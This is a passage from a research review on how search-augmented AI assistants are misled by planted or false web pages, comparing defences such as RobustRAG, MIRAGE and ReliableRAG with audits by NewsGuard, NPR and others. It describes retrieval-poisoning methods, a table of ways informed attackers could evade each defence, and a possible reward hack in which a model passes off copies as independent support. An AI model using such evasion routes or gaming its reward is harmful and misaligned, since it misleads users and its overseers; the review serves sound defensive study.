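Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 recent news questions with Mistral-7B. One of the ten passages was planted:

| Measure | Ordinary retrieval | RobustRAG with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no planted passage | 69% | 71% |
| Accuracy with a planted false passage | 16% | 72% |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 15% |
| Accuracy guaranteed against any single planted passage | None | 38% |

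The last row means that for 38 of the 100 questions, no text in the planted passage could have made the answer wrong, even if the attacker knew the question, the model and the defence. The gap between 38% and 72% includes questions that RobustRAG answered correctly in the test but might get wrong under a better attack.

RobustRAG did not reduce accuracy on these questions, but it lowered the quality of longer answers. When the model wrote biographies without an attack, its quality score fell from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on the version of RobustRAG. Isolating the passages also stops the model from combining facts from different passages, and Xiang and colleagues left questions that require this for later work. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

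### Comparing claims across documents

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, look for contradictions between documents before the model answers. MIRAGE splits the retrieved passages into sentences and treats each as a claim. A small model trained to recognize support and contradiction then compares claims from different passages. MIRAGE also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked claims. Each claim receives a score:

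score = log(1 + number of supporting claims) + α × trust in the domain + β × relevance

The constants α and β set how much trust and relevance affect the score. Because of the logarithm, each additional supporter adds less than the one before. Three supporters add about 1.4 to the score, and nine add about 2.3. MIRAGE then discards claims that score poorly or contradict the others. If the remaining claims have few contradictions and come from enough different domains, the model writes its answer from them. If not, MIRAGE blocks the search results and the model answers from memory.

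For the test, GPT-4o-mini rewrote true passages to contain errors, such as a changed date or an invented committee. The researchers then supplied 20 passages that were all true, half false or all false. They scored the answers on how many factual claims they made and how many of those the evidence supported. Without documents, GPT-5-mini scored 70.3 out of 100. These are its other scores, averaged over four sets of questions, with the share of questions on which MIRAGE blocked the search results:

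| Passages | Ordinary retrieval | MIRAGE | Search results blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 82.7 | 83.6 | 12.8% |
| Half false | 54.4 | 80.5 | 51.4% |
| All false | 37.7 | 73.7 | 100% |

When half the passages were false, MIRAGE recovered nearly all the lost quality. When all were false, it protected the model by making it answer from memory. The model then scored 73.7, slightly above the 70.3 it scored without documents. Blocking passages can't explain that difference, but the prompt for blocked questions may have helped, because it told the model to avoid speculation and state its uncertainty.

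However, MIRAGE blocked the search for about one question in eight even when every passage was true. The average score didn't fall, because the model knew enough to answer many of the questions without the search. For events after the training cutoff, the same false rejections could leave the model with no answer or an outdated one.

The test also favored MIRAGE because GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so the false passages often disagreed with one another. Pages in a real campaign repeat the same claim. If they appeared on several domains, they would support one another without contradiction and meet the requirement for different domains. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that MIRAGE may treat coordinated misinformation as trustworthy. This kind of false agreement worked best in SearchGEO.

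They also retested RobustRAG with half or all of the passages false, conditions its guarantee does not cover. With GPT-4o-mini, it did worse than ordinary retrieval on three of the four question sets when half the passages were false, and on all four when all the passages were false. With Qwen3-8B, it did better than ordinary retrieval in every test.

### Scoring individual facts

A document can be mostly true and wrong on one point, so rejecting it whole may lose useful information. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, published in August, break documents into small statements with a subject, a relation and an object. One example makes Albert Einstein the first winner of the physics Nobel, in 1921. The person and the prize are real, but the relation between them is false. An evaluator model scores the credibility of each statement from 0 to 10, and ReliableRAG combines this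 with its relevance to the question:

reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Another model then links the most reliable statements into a chain of evidence, which suits questions that require several steps.

Jiang and colleagues tested ReliableRAG on three collections of such questions, adding one false document to each question. They used both ideal credibility scores and scores from an evaluator model. These are the shares of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B, for one of two versions of the method:

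| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval, one false document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| ReliableRAG, evaluator's scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| Excluding documents with low evaluator scores | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |

ReliableRAG performed 10 to 16 percentage points worse in the realistic test, which used scores from the evaluator. On HotpotQA, it was then less than two points better than excluding the suspicious documents. Its larger advantage on the other collections may have little to do with handling false documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it beat ordinary retrieval even when ordinary retrieval was given no false documents, which suggests that the chains of evidence help with multi-step questions in general.

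The evaluator relies on its own training to judge that Einstein was not the first winner. ReliableRAG therefore uses what a model has already learned more carefully, but it can't supply knowledge the evaluator lacks. Without that knowledge, the evaluator can overlook a false claim, and it could also give a low score to a new and accurate one.

### Training models to weigh credibility

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with models trained for a similar purpose. Pan and colleagues introduced CAG in 2024, which teaches a model to treat documents according to credibility labels that someone still has to supply. Knowledgeable-R1, from 2025, rewards a model for balancing its memory against the documents, so that it can rely on memory when the documents are misleading.

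Knowledgeable-R1's answers exactly matched the expected answers on 26.8% of the HotpotQA questions with one false document. Three general models of similar size scored 18.5% to 20.1% with ordinary retrieval. CAG scored only 5.8%, partly because its long explanations couldn't match the expected answers exactly. The systems started from different models, so these results don't isolate the effect of the training.

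A newer approach trains a separate reward model to score how an answer uses its sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, published in October, score each answer with up to six checks, in order:

1. A main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited documents support it.
3. Their support comes from at least two independent origins.
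4. The answer doesn't miss a conflict between the documents.
5. If there is a conflict, the answer attributes each side to its source. If there is none, it doesn't overstate or understate the agreement.
6. If there is a conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, how recent they are and their internal consistency.

The score is the number of the first check the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all, and the reward is (score − 1) / 6. An answer that cites three copies of one news agency report fails the third check, so its reward is 2/6.

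Checks like these catch problems that a test of the final answer misses. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 85 (33%), the cited support was not independent, and another 32 (12.5%) did not address a conflict.

The researchers then used a small reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers to 512 questions, and the average rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 after. Much of the gain came from basic citation. The share of answers that failed the first check fell from 36% to 4%, while the share that passed every check rose from 4.9% to 9.8%. Of the answers that reached the fourth check, 39% missed a conflict before training and 35% did afterwards. More answers reached that check after training, so the figures aren't strictly comparable,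 but the model seems to have learned more about finding support than about noticing disagreement.

### What the reward must contain

Zhao and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the reward, so an answer can get full marks when two independent pages make the same mistake. An honest answer based on the only accurate page about a subject fails the second check and gets 1/6. A model might learn to present copies as independent support to score higher. The researchers checked for this risk by calculating the highest score an honest answer could reach. But a reward for truth alone would have accepted all 256 of the Yuanbao answers, so a good reward needs to score both truth and independent support.

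It also needs a suitable mix of documents. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and receives one page. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0. The last column shows a model with some judgment, which accepts 95% of true pages and 20% of false ones and otherwise abstains:

| Share of training pages that are false | Accept every page | Reject every page | Use judgment |
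|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 90% | −0.80 | 0 | −0.09 |

If almost all the training pages are true, the model gets the most reward by accepting every page, and if almost all are false, by rejecting every page. Training must include enough of both for the model to get the most reward by judging each page. The examples must also include true pages that correct the model's memory and false pages that contradict it. Otherwise the model could get the reward by always following the page or always following its memory.

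An even mix creates another difficulty, because far fewer pages are false in ordinary use. A developer can correct for this if the model learns to estimate the probability that a page is false. Penalizing the square of the error in each estimate encourages accurate probabilities, since the expected penalty is lowest when the model states the true one. Suppose that a model trained on an even mix gives a page an 80% chance of being false. If only 2% of pages are false in ordinary use, the odds that this one is false become:

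(80 / 20) × (2 / 98) ≈ 0.08

The probability that the page is false is then about 7.5%, so for most purposes the model should use it. In a data void, where half the pages might be false, the probability would remain 80%, and the model should usually reject the page.

### Asking a second time

Users can ask an assistant to re-examine a claim. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online claims with a method called SIFT, advises users in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* to enter a claim first and then ask for the evidence for and against it. In his example, a post blamed the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. Google's AI Mode at first largely restated the post's argument. When Caulfield asked for the evidence on both sides, it added the argument that leagues earn too little to keep many bowling centers open.

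The follow-up can lead the assistant to search for opposing pages that it would not have found from the original question. It also doesn't suggest which answer the user expects. Willison (2025) describes another of Caulfield's examples, a photo wrongly said to show a woman named Shirley Slade. AI Mode usually identified the error but occasionally accepted the claim. When asked for the evidence for and against the photo being real, it took no side at first but concluded that the photo was fake.

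Caulfield reports running more than a thousand tests while working with Google on a training course for AI Mode, and finding that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average. An automatic grader built by Caulfield scored the answers. For tests of this kind, Caulfield first investigates a claim and lists the evidence a good answer should include. This measures completeness reasonably well, but an answer could include more of the expected evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. The post gives no figures for how much the answers improved or how often a follow-up made a correct answer worse.

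Asking "Are you sure?" is a different kind of follow-up, because it suggests that the answer is wrong without asking for evidence. Caulfield found it a bad prompt in what he called a very minimal test. TELUS Digital, a technology services company, ran a more controlled test of the same words on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to eCommerceNews, the test used 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with a single correct answer, and Gemini 3 Pro largely kept its correct answers when challenged. The questions involved no retrieved documents, so the test didn't measure whether asking again helps a model reject a false page.

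A controlled test of Caulfield's advice would give models both true and false pages, then compare the neutral follow-up with a second attempt at the original question. This comparison would help show whether any improvement came from the follow-up itself or from the extra search or chance differences between answers. The test would also need to count correct answers that got worse. Pagadala and colleagues found that Nemotron often returned to its own earlier error even when it had the right passages, so a second question in the same conversation may not be enough for some models.

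### Current models and informed attackers

A defence can look strong because nobody has yet tried to get around it. Xiang and colleagues point out that better attacks have repeatedly broken defences that seemed robust in their first tests. Of the methods above, only RobustRAG has a guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows how it works. Its tests used Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are all now several generations old.

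The other methods leave an attacker fairly obvious options:

| Defence | Newest model it protected in the test | How an informed attacker might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Filter from Dong and colleagues | Models from 2025 | Rewrite the page until the filter accepts it |
| NewsGuard's guardrail | A commercial model from 2025 | Invent a new claim and publish it on a site without a bad rating |
| MIRAGE | GPT-5-mini | Repeat one claim on several domains |
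| ReliableRAG | Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Choose a subject the evaluator knows nothing about |

Publishing one claim on several sites takes little skill, and propagandists already do it. NewsGuard estimates that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network publishes an average of about 18,000 articles per false claim.

In tests on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, Bi and colleagues' cautious prompt lowered the average rate of fake recommendations, but the researchers had not written the planted pages to defeat it. Wan and colleagues tested intent warnings on GPT-5 against evidence that had been rewritten to be persuasive, but not to get past the warnings.

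## How deployed assistants have performed in outside tests

In a deployed assistant, the search engine, the model and the interface all affect the answer. Outsiders can test the assistant by asking it questions, but they usually see only the answer and its citations, not everything it retrieved. Their figures therefore rarely measure how often the assistant adopts false claims from the pages it retrieves. A wrong answer may come from a false page, the model's memory or the wording of the question.

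### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

NewsGuard regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading in the news. It benefits commercially when the chatbots do badly, because it sells the data used by the guardrail described earlier. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard words its prompts in three ways. Neutral prompts ask whether the claim is true, leading prompts assume that it is, and malicious prompts try to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

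NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results for ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The last row is the remainder:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

In NewsGuard's tests of chatbots, false answers nearly doubled, but debunks also became more common. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that a broader failure rate, which counts refusals as well as false answers, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with a false answer.

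The chatbots may not have become worse at judging claims. They repeated the false claim in 26% of their answers in 2024 (18/69) and 35% in 2025, but the questions they declined in 2024 may have been the hardest. If they did exactly as well in 2025 on the kinds of question they used to answer, they would have repeated the claim in 17 of the 31 cases per hundred that they used to decline, and debunked it in the other 14.

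NewsGuard blames the increase on web search, which exposed chatbots to unreliable pages. The comparison can't isolate that effect, because the models and the false claims had also changed. The choice of claims alone can change the results substantially. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, and the rate rose by 15 percentage points in the month before the August audit. The broader failure rate had fallen from 40% to 25% the month before that.

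Swings of this size are unsurprising if each audit covers only ten claims, as NewsGuard's 2026 audits do. If the failure rate varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over ten claims has a standard error of 25/√10, or about 8 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 11 points, so a 15-point change could easily come from the choice of claims.

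Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain. Axios reports that Gemini's rate of false answers rose from 7% to 17% over the year. If each chatbot answered 30 prompts, as in the later audits, that is an increase from two to five. The highest rates in 2025, Inflection's 57% and Perplexity's 47%, are too far above Gemini's for chance to easily explain the difference.

### What the three kinds of prompt measure

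The 35% figure combines all three kinds of prompt, which test different abilities. A neutral prompt tests whether the assistant can detect that a claim is false. A leading prompt also tests whether it will contradict the user. With a malicious prompt, the user may ask for a propaganda article, which the assistant could write even if it can detect that the content is false.

NewsGuard defends this mixture in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that real users include propagandists and people with agendas. That is a good reason to test all three kinds of question, but the combined rate would represent ordinary use only if a third of real questions were malicious. It also doesn't measure how often an innocent question gets a false answer.

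In a July 2026 audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts, asking about each claim in English and Mandarin. The main results, which cover neutral and leading prompts but exclude malicious ones, show that the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. For example, when asked in English, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. When asked the same question in Mandarin, it confirmed the story and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

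The claims were the same in both languages, so this comparison is more informative than one between different months. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the pages available in each language. Chatbots also repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West, perhaps because fewer international outlets cover Taiwanese news. But the language of a question can also affect what a model reproduces from its training data. Lin and Blachez cite a study in *Nature* that found state-coordinated phrasing in almost a quarter of the material about Chinese leaders and institutions in one widely used training dataset. Contrary to the overall pattern, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

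The following month, Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, compared seven Chinese chatbots with ten Western ones on pro-China claims. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time and the Western ones 24%. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that the Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%. If all the other failures were false answers, the Chinese chatbots repeated the claims about 29% of the time and the Western ones about 23.5%.

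Refusals therefore account for most of the gap, as NewsGuard says. But when the Chinese chatbots answered, they were wrong about 38% of the time (29 of 76 answers), compared with 24% for the Western ones. DeepSeek, for instance, stated that China had blockaded four major Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025, which NewsGuard says is false. Refusals can also be a form of censorship. The Chinese chatbots refused to address several claims about Taiwan that Western chatbots discussed.

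### Chatbots, AI summaries and search links

An assistant that sometimes repeats propaganda may still be better than the search engine a person would otherwise use. NPR, the American public broadcaster, tested this with NewsGuard in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its fact checks. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true.

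NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR collected results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, including AI summaries from the first three. It judged each AI answer on three points:

- whether the opening answered the question accurately or challenged its false premise
- whether any part of the body accurately analyzed the premise or the sources
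- whether the answer reached the right conclusion

Answers that met all three conditions were debunks, those that met none were complete failures, and NPR called the rest muddled. Meta AI's false answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, for example, mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

The six chatbots debunked about three quarters of the false narratives. All of them rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The search engines' AI summaries debunked a smaller majority. Google's summaries succeeded most of the time, Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's success rate was between the two. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

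To compare AI answers with ordinary search, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A page of search links failed if every relevant link on it repeated the story uncritically. By these standards, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while AI summaries failed more often than search engines.

The test for search links was lenient. A page passed if it had one sound link, even if that link came last and most people would never open it. A page with no relevant links apparently passed too. A stricter test would probably have widened the chatbots' lead over the search engines, and might have narrowed or reversed the search engines' lead over AI summaries.

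Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The first objection matters more for the debunk rate than for the comparison with search, because that comparison didn't count partly critical answers as failures. The second is correct and limits what the result means, but it doesn't make the result wrong, because NPR measured what happens when someone asks about a piece of state propaganda rather than how often people do so.

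NewsGuard's commercial interest is less concerning here than in its own audits, because NPR did the scoring and the main finding favored chatbots. However, the choice of narratives may have helped the chatbots. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15, and some had circulated for seven months, so chatbots could often find a published correction.

### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact tried to test chatbots on claims before corrections had been published. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

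An error rate can't be calculated from the 39 listed cases without the total number of questions. Of these cases, 33 came before publication and 6 after. A single case can involve several chatbots. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window, which counts as one case. The trial also tests the handling of images more than of written evidence, because 32 of the cases involve pictures or video. In many of these, the assistant had to recognize an AI-generated image, or footage from another time or place.

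In a few cases, an assistant has relied on a false page. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. But it added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and cited fake news articles as evidence.

Five of the six later cases repeated an earlier error, and the sixth was Grok's new claim that Zohran Mamdani was not mayor of New York. Some answers improved because of the fact checks. Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected their earlier claims about a fake image of burning ambulances and an invented confrontation in Parliament. The cause of other corrections is less clear, since other outlets may have published the truth in the meantime and an assistant can give different answers to the same question.

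OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface, which differs from the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the original images. Google said that Full Fact had tested outdated models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in its own test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact checks were already online, so the result can't show what the website would have answered earlier. Full Fact also has an interest in the outcome, since it argues that chatbots can't replace fact-checkers and is developing its own chatbot benchmark.

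### Ordinary questions about the news

Audits built around false claims don't show how assistants handle the rest of the news. Suzgun and colleagues, whose altered questions appeared earlier, mainly tested six chatbots on unaltered ones. Over 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Most of the researchers are at Stanford University, and two have ties to the company Together AI. The table adds the results on the altered English questions, including a figure for Gemini 3 Pro from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026):

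| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, questions with a false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested |

The ordinary scores are probably higher than the accuracy users would experience. Without answer options, accuracy on one day's questions fell by 16 to 17 points. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have given it a slight advantage.

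Some errors on altered questions were less serious than the scores make them look. One question attributed a figure about the policy plan Project 2025 to the Heritage Foundation, when the BBC had attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that answered "53%" gave the right number but did not correct the source.

Without search, accuracy on the ordinary English questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. This is consistent with NewsGuard's view that search exposes chatbots to falsehoods, because the BBC questions concerned real events with reliable coverage, while NewsGuard chooses false stories that are still spreading.

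Better rejection of false pages would have prevented few of the BBC errors. Most began in the search step, with 38.8% coming from finding nothing useful and 32.7% from relying on a related page, which was not necessarily false. For example, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model gave 10% from an English-language industry site, while the BBC Hindi report gave 7%. Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

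In 8.2% of the errors, the model overrode the evidence it had retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. These 123 cases were about 1% of all 12,600 answers, so models rarely rejected good evidence, but such cases made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors. These shares are approximate because three language models categorized the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them.

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems, ran a larger test in spring 2026, giving 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. About 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. ChatGPT made an error in about 9% of answers, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained an error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

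Counting an answer as wrong if it contains any error penalizes long answers. If a chatbot gets 2% of its factual claims wrong, about 10% of its answers with five claims will contain an error, compared with about 33% of its answers with 20 claims. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude could therefore partly reflect differences in the length or detail of their answers. Many of the errors were also small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars.

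Forum AI used AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The 14% disagreement is larger than ChatGPT's error rate, so that rate is especially uncertain. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. Forum AI also reported that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed, but that figure counts partisan bias and citations of foreign state media as well as factual errors, so it isn't the share of answers that were false.

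Public broadcasters ran a similar test for EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. They counted poor sourcing as a failure, so an accurate answer with a bad citation could count against an assistant, which was not the case in the BBC question test. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds* reports sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers. The broadcasters have a stake in how assistants use and credit their journalism.

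### Citations of state media

Forum AI found that about 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited foreign state-controlled media. ChatGPT cited such media in 51% of its foreign policy answers but had the lowest rate of factual errors. Claude had the best average score for source quality but made errors in 41% of its answers. Citing a poor source therefore doesn't reliably indicate that an answer is wrong. For example, Claude cited China's *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has, a fact that a state newspaper can report correctly.

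The wording of a question affects which sources appear in the answer. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. With about 100 answers of each kind, the difference between neutral and biased questions could be due to chance, but the difference between neutral and malicious ones probably isn't. The study comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which campaigns against disinformation and recommends that chatbots block or label Russian state-attributed sources.

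Some malicious questions asked for a Russian claim or material supporting it, so citing Russian media was partly what the user had requested. Other citations are harder to excuse. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports for Euronews that chatbots such as Gemini cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including for a claim that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products.

The totals depend heavily on the definition of propaganda. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) concludes that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. FDD, a Washington think tank focused on threats to US security, counted material "aligned with the interests of U.S. adversaries", a broader category than government-controlled media. NPR used databases of state-controlled and state-aligned sites and found that AI answers cited these sites about as often as search engines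 linked to them.

NPR also noticed that such sites appeared more often in Claude's failures than in its successful debunks. The sites may have misled Claude, but a shortage of reliable reporting could have caused both the poor citations and the poor answers.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree most about the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. The American Sunlight Project counted 182 domains in the network, which together publish about 3.6 million articles a year. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (Sadeghi, 2026) argues that the network floods the web so that AI models will absorb its claims, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Sadeghi co-wrote the NewsGuard audit and now works for Alethea, which sells tools for detecting such campaigns.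 *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered the network out of its training data because of this threat.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, attributes chatbots' false answers to a shortage of reliable pages rather than to deliberate manipulation. The researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

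All 34 citations of Pravda came in response to narrow prompts, either taken from NewsGuard's report or written by the researchers to match obscure Pravda stories. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to a broader range of questions, and conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when little else is available.

The researchers also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. These differences could explain much of the gap between a third and 5%, but timing may also matter. The researchers ran their test on April 22, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings. By then chatbots could find the debunks, and companies had had time to respond.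 In an informal test that UTS (2025) describes, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers, but that test also took place months later.

The concentration of citations on narrow prompts can't settle the dispute between the grooming and data void explanations, because it would be expected under either one. Grooming is a publisher's tactic, and data voids help it work. A campaign that publishes thousands of copies of an invented story will work best where nobody else has covered the subject. An invented story also creates its own void, since no reliable outlet has written about it yet. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, and Lawfare describes disinformation as exploiting data voids. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, as NPR summarizes it, found that AI tools are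 wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which fits both explanations.

It matters more whether false claims reach the answer through training or through search, because the remedies differ. Filtering training data would not stop the assistant from finding a false page today, and blocking a site from search would not remove what a model has already learned. Researchers could separate the two by asking the same questions with search turned off, or by removing Pravda pages from the search results and seeing which answers change.

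Published results suggest that Pravda links explain only some of the false answers. In the *Misinformation Review* study, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini may have used Pravda pages without citing them, learned the claims in training, or accepted what the prompt implied. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers, far fewer than the number of links to other Russian state-attributed sources.

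Planted hoaxes give clearer evidence about search, because an invented subject has no other source. Guerra and colleagues got harmless inventions into chatbots' answers with only one page per subject, and fake reviews of the Apollo-9 fitness tracker also worked on several chatbots. A publisher therefore doesn't need millions of articles to influence an assistant where reliable information is missing. These tests don't show whether that many articles would help a false story compete with accurate coverage.

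### Why the results do not form a trend

The headline figures look similar enough to put on one graph, but they count different things:

| Test | What the questions concerned | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False news claims, with some malicious prompts | Repeating the claim or declining to answer | 35% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Claims linked to Kremlin disinformation | Supporting the claim | 5% |
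| Suzgun and colleagues | Details of same-day BBC reports | Choosing a wrong option | 4–31%, depending on the chatbot |
| Forum AI | News, politics and consumer topics | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| NPR, chatbots only | State-backed false narratives | Anything less than a full debunk | About 25% |

Comparing even NewsGuard's own results can mislead. Its rate of repeated claims was 35% in August 2025 and 24% in the English part of the July 2026 audit, but the later figure leaves out malicious prompts, covers only pro-China claims and includes DeepSeek. In between, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% for another set of ten claims. Similarly, an earlier NewsGuard audit of Chinese chatbots found a 60% failure rate in English, compared with 53% in August 2026, but it tested five chatbots instead of seven.

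Scoring the same answers differently can also change the result. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarizes a NewsGuard audit of 570 answers, of which 152 repeated a false claim without a disclaimer and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer. The failure rate is 32% if the answers with disclaimers count as failures and 27% if they don't.

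If auditors ask the same questions every year, scores could improve even if assistants remain just as likely to repeat a new falsehood. Fact-checkers publish corrections, and companies sometimes fix the particular answers that auditors report. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. New questions avoid this, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones.

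An auditor could reduce the second problem by using many more new claims in each audit. With 100 claims instead of ten, and the same assumed variation between them, the standard error of the difference between two audits would fall from about 11 points to 3.5. The auditor would also need to keep the prompt wording and scoring rule fixed, and report results for neutral, leading and malicious prompts separately.

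## Whether better rejection would reduce misinformation

A false page misleads someone only if the assistant repeats it and the user believes the answer. Making models better at rejecting false pages should therefore reduce misinformation, but only if four premises hold:

1. Assistants retrieve false documents often enough to matter.
2. The model's judgment, more than the search ranking or the page design, decides what the user reads.
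3. Users believe the answer and seldom check it.
4. Side effects don't cancel the gain.

A simple formula connects them:

users misled = questions × share that retrieve a decisive false page × adoption rate × share of users who believe the answer

Suppose, for illustration, that people ask a search-augmented assistant 100 million questions, and for 0.5% of them it retrieves a page with a false claim that would make its answer wrong if adopted. If the assistant adopts the claim in 25% of those cases, it gives 125,000 false answers. If 40% of the users who receive these answers believe them, 50,000 people are misled. Halving the adoption rate would reduce that to 25,000.

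### How often a false page decides the answer

Google and DuckDuckGo objected that few people ask the kind of questions in NPR's test of state propaganda. How often people ask them matters to the calculation. If only 0.005% of questions retrieved a decisive false page, the same assistant would mislead 500 people instead of 50,000.

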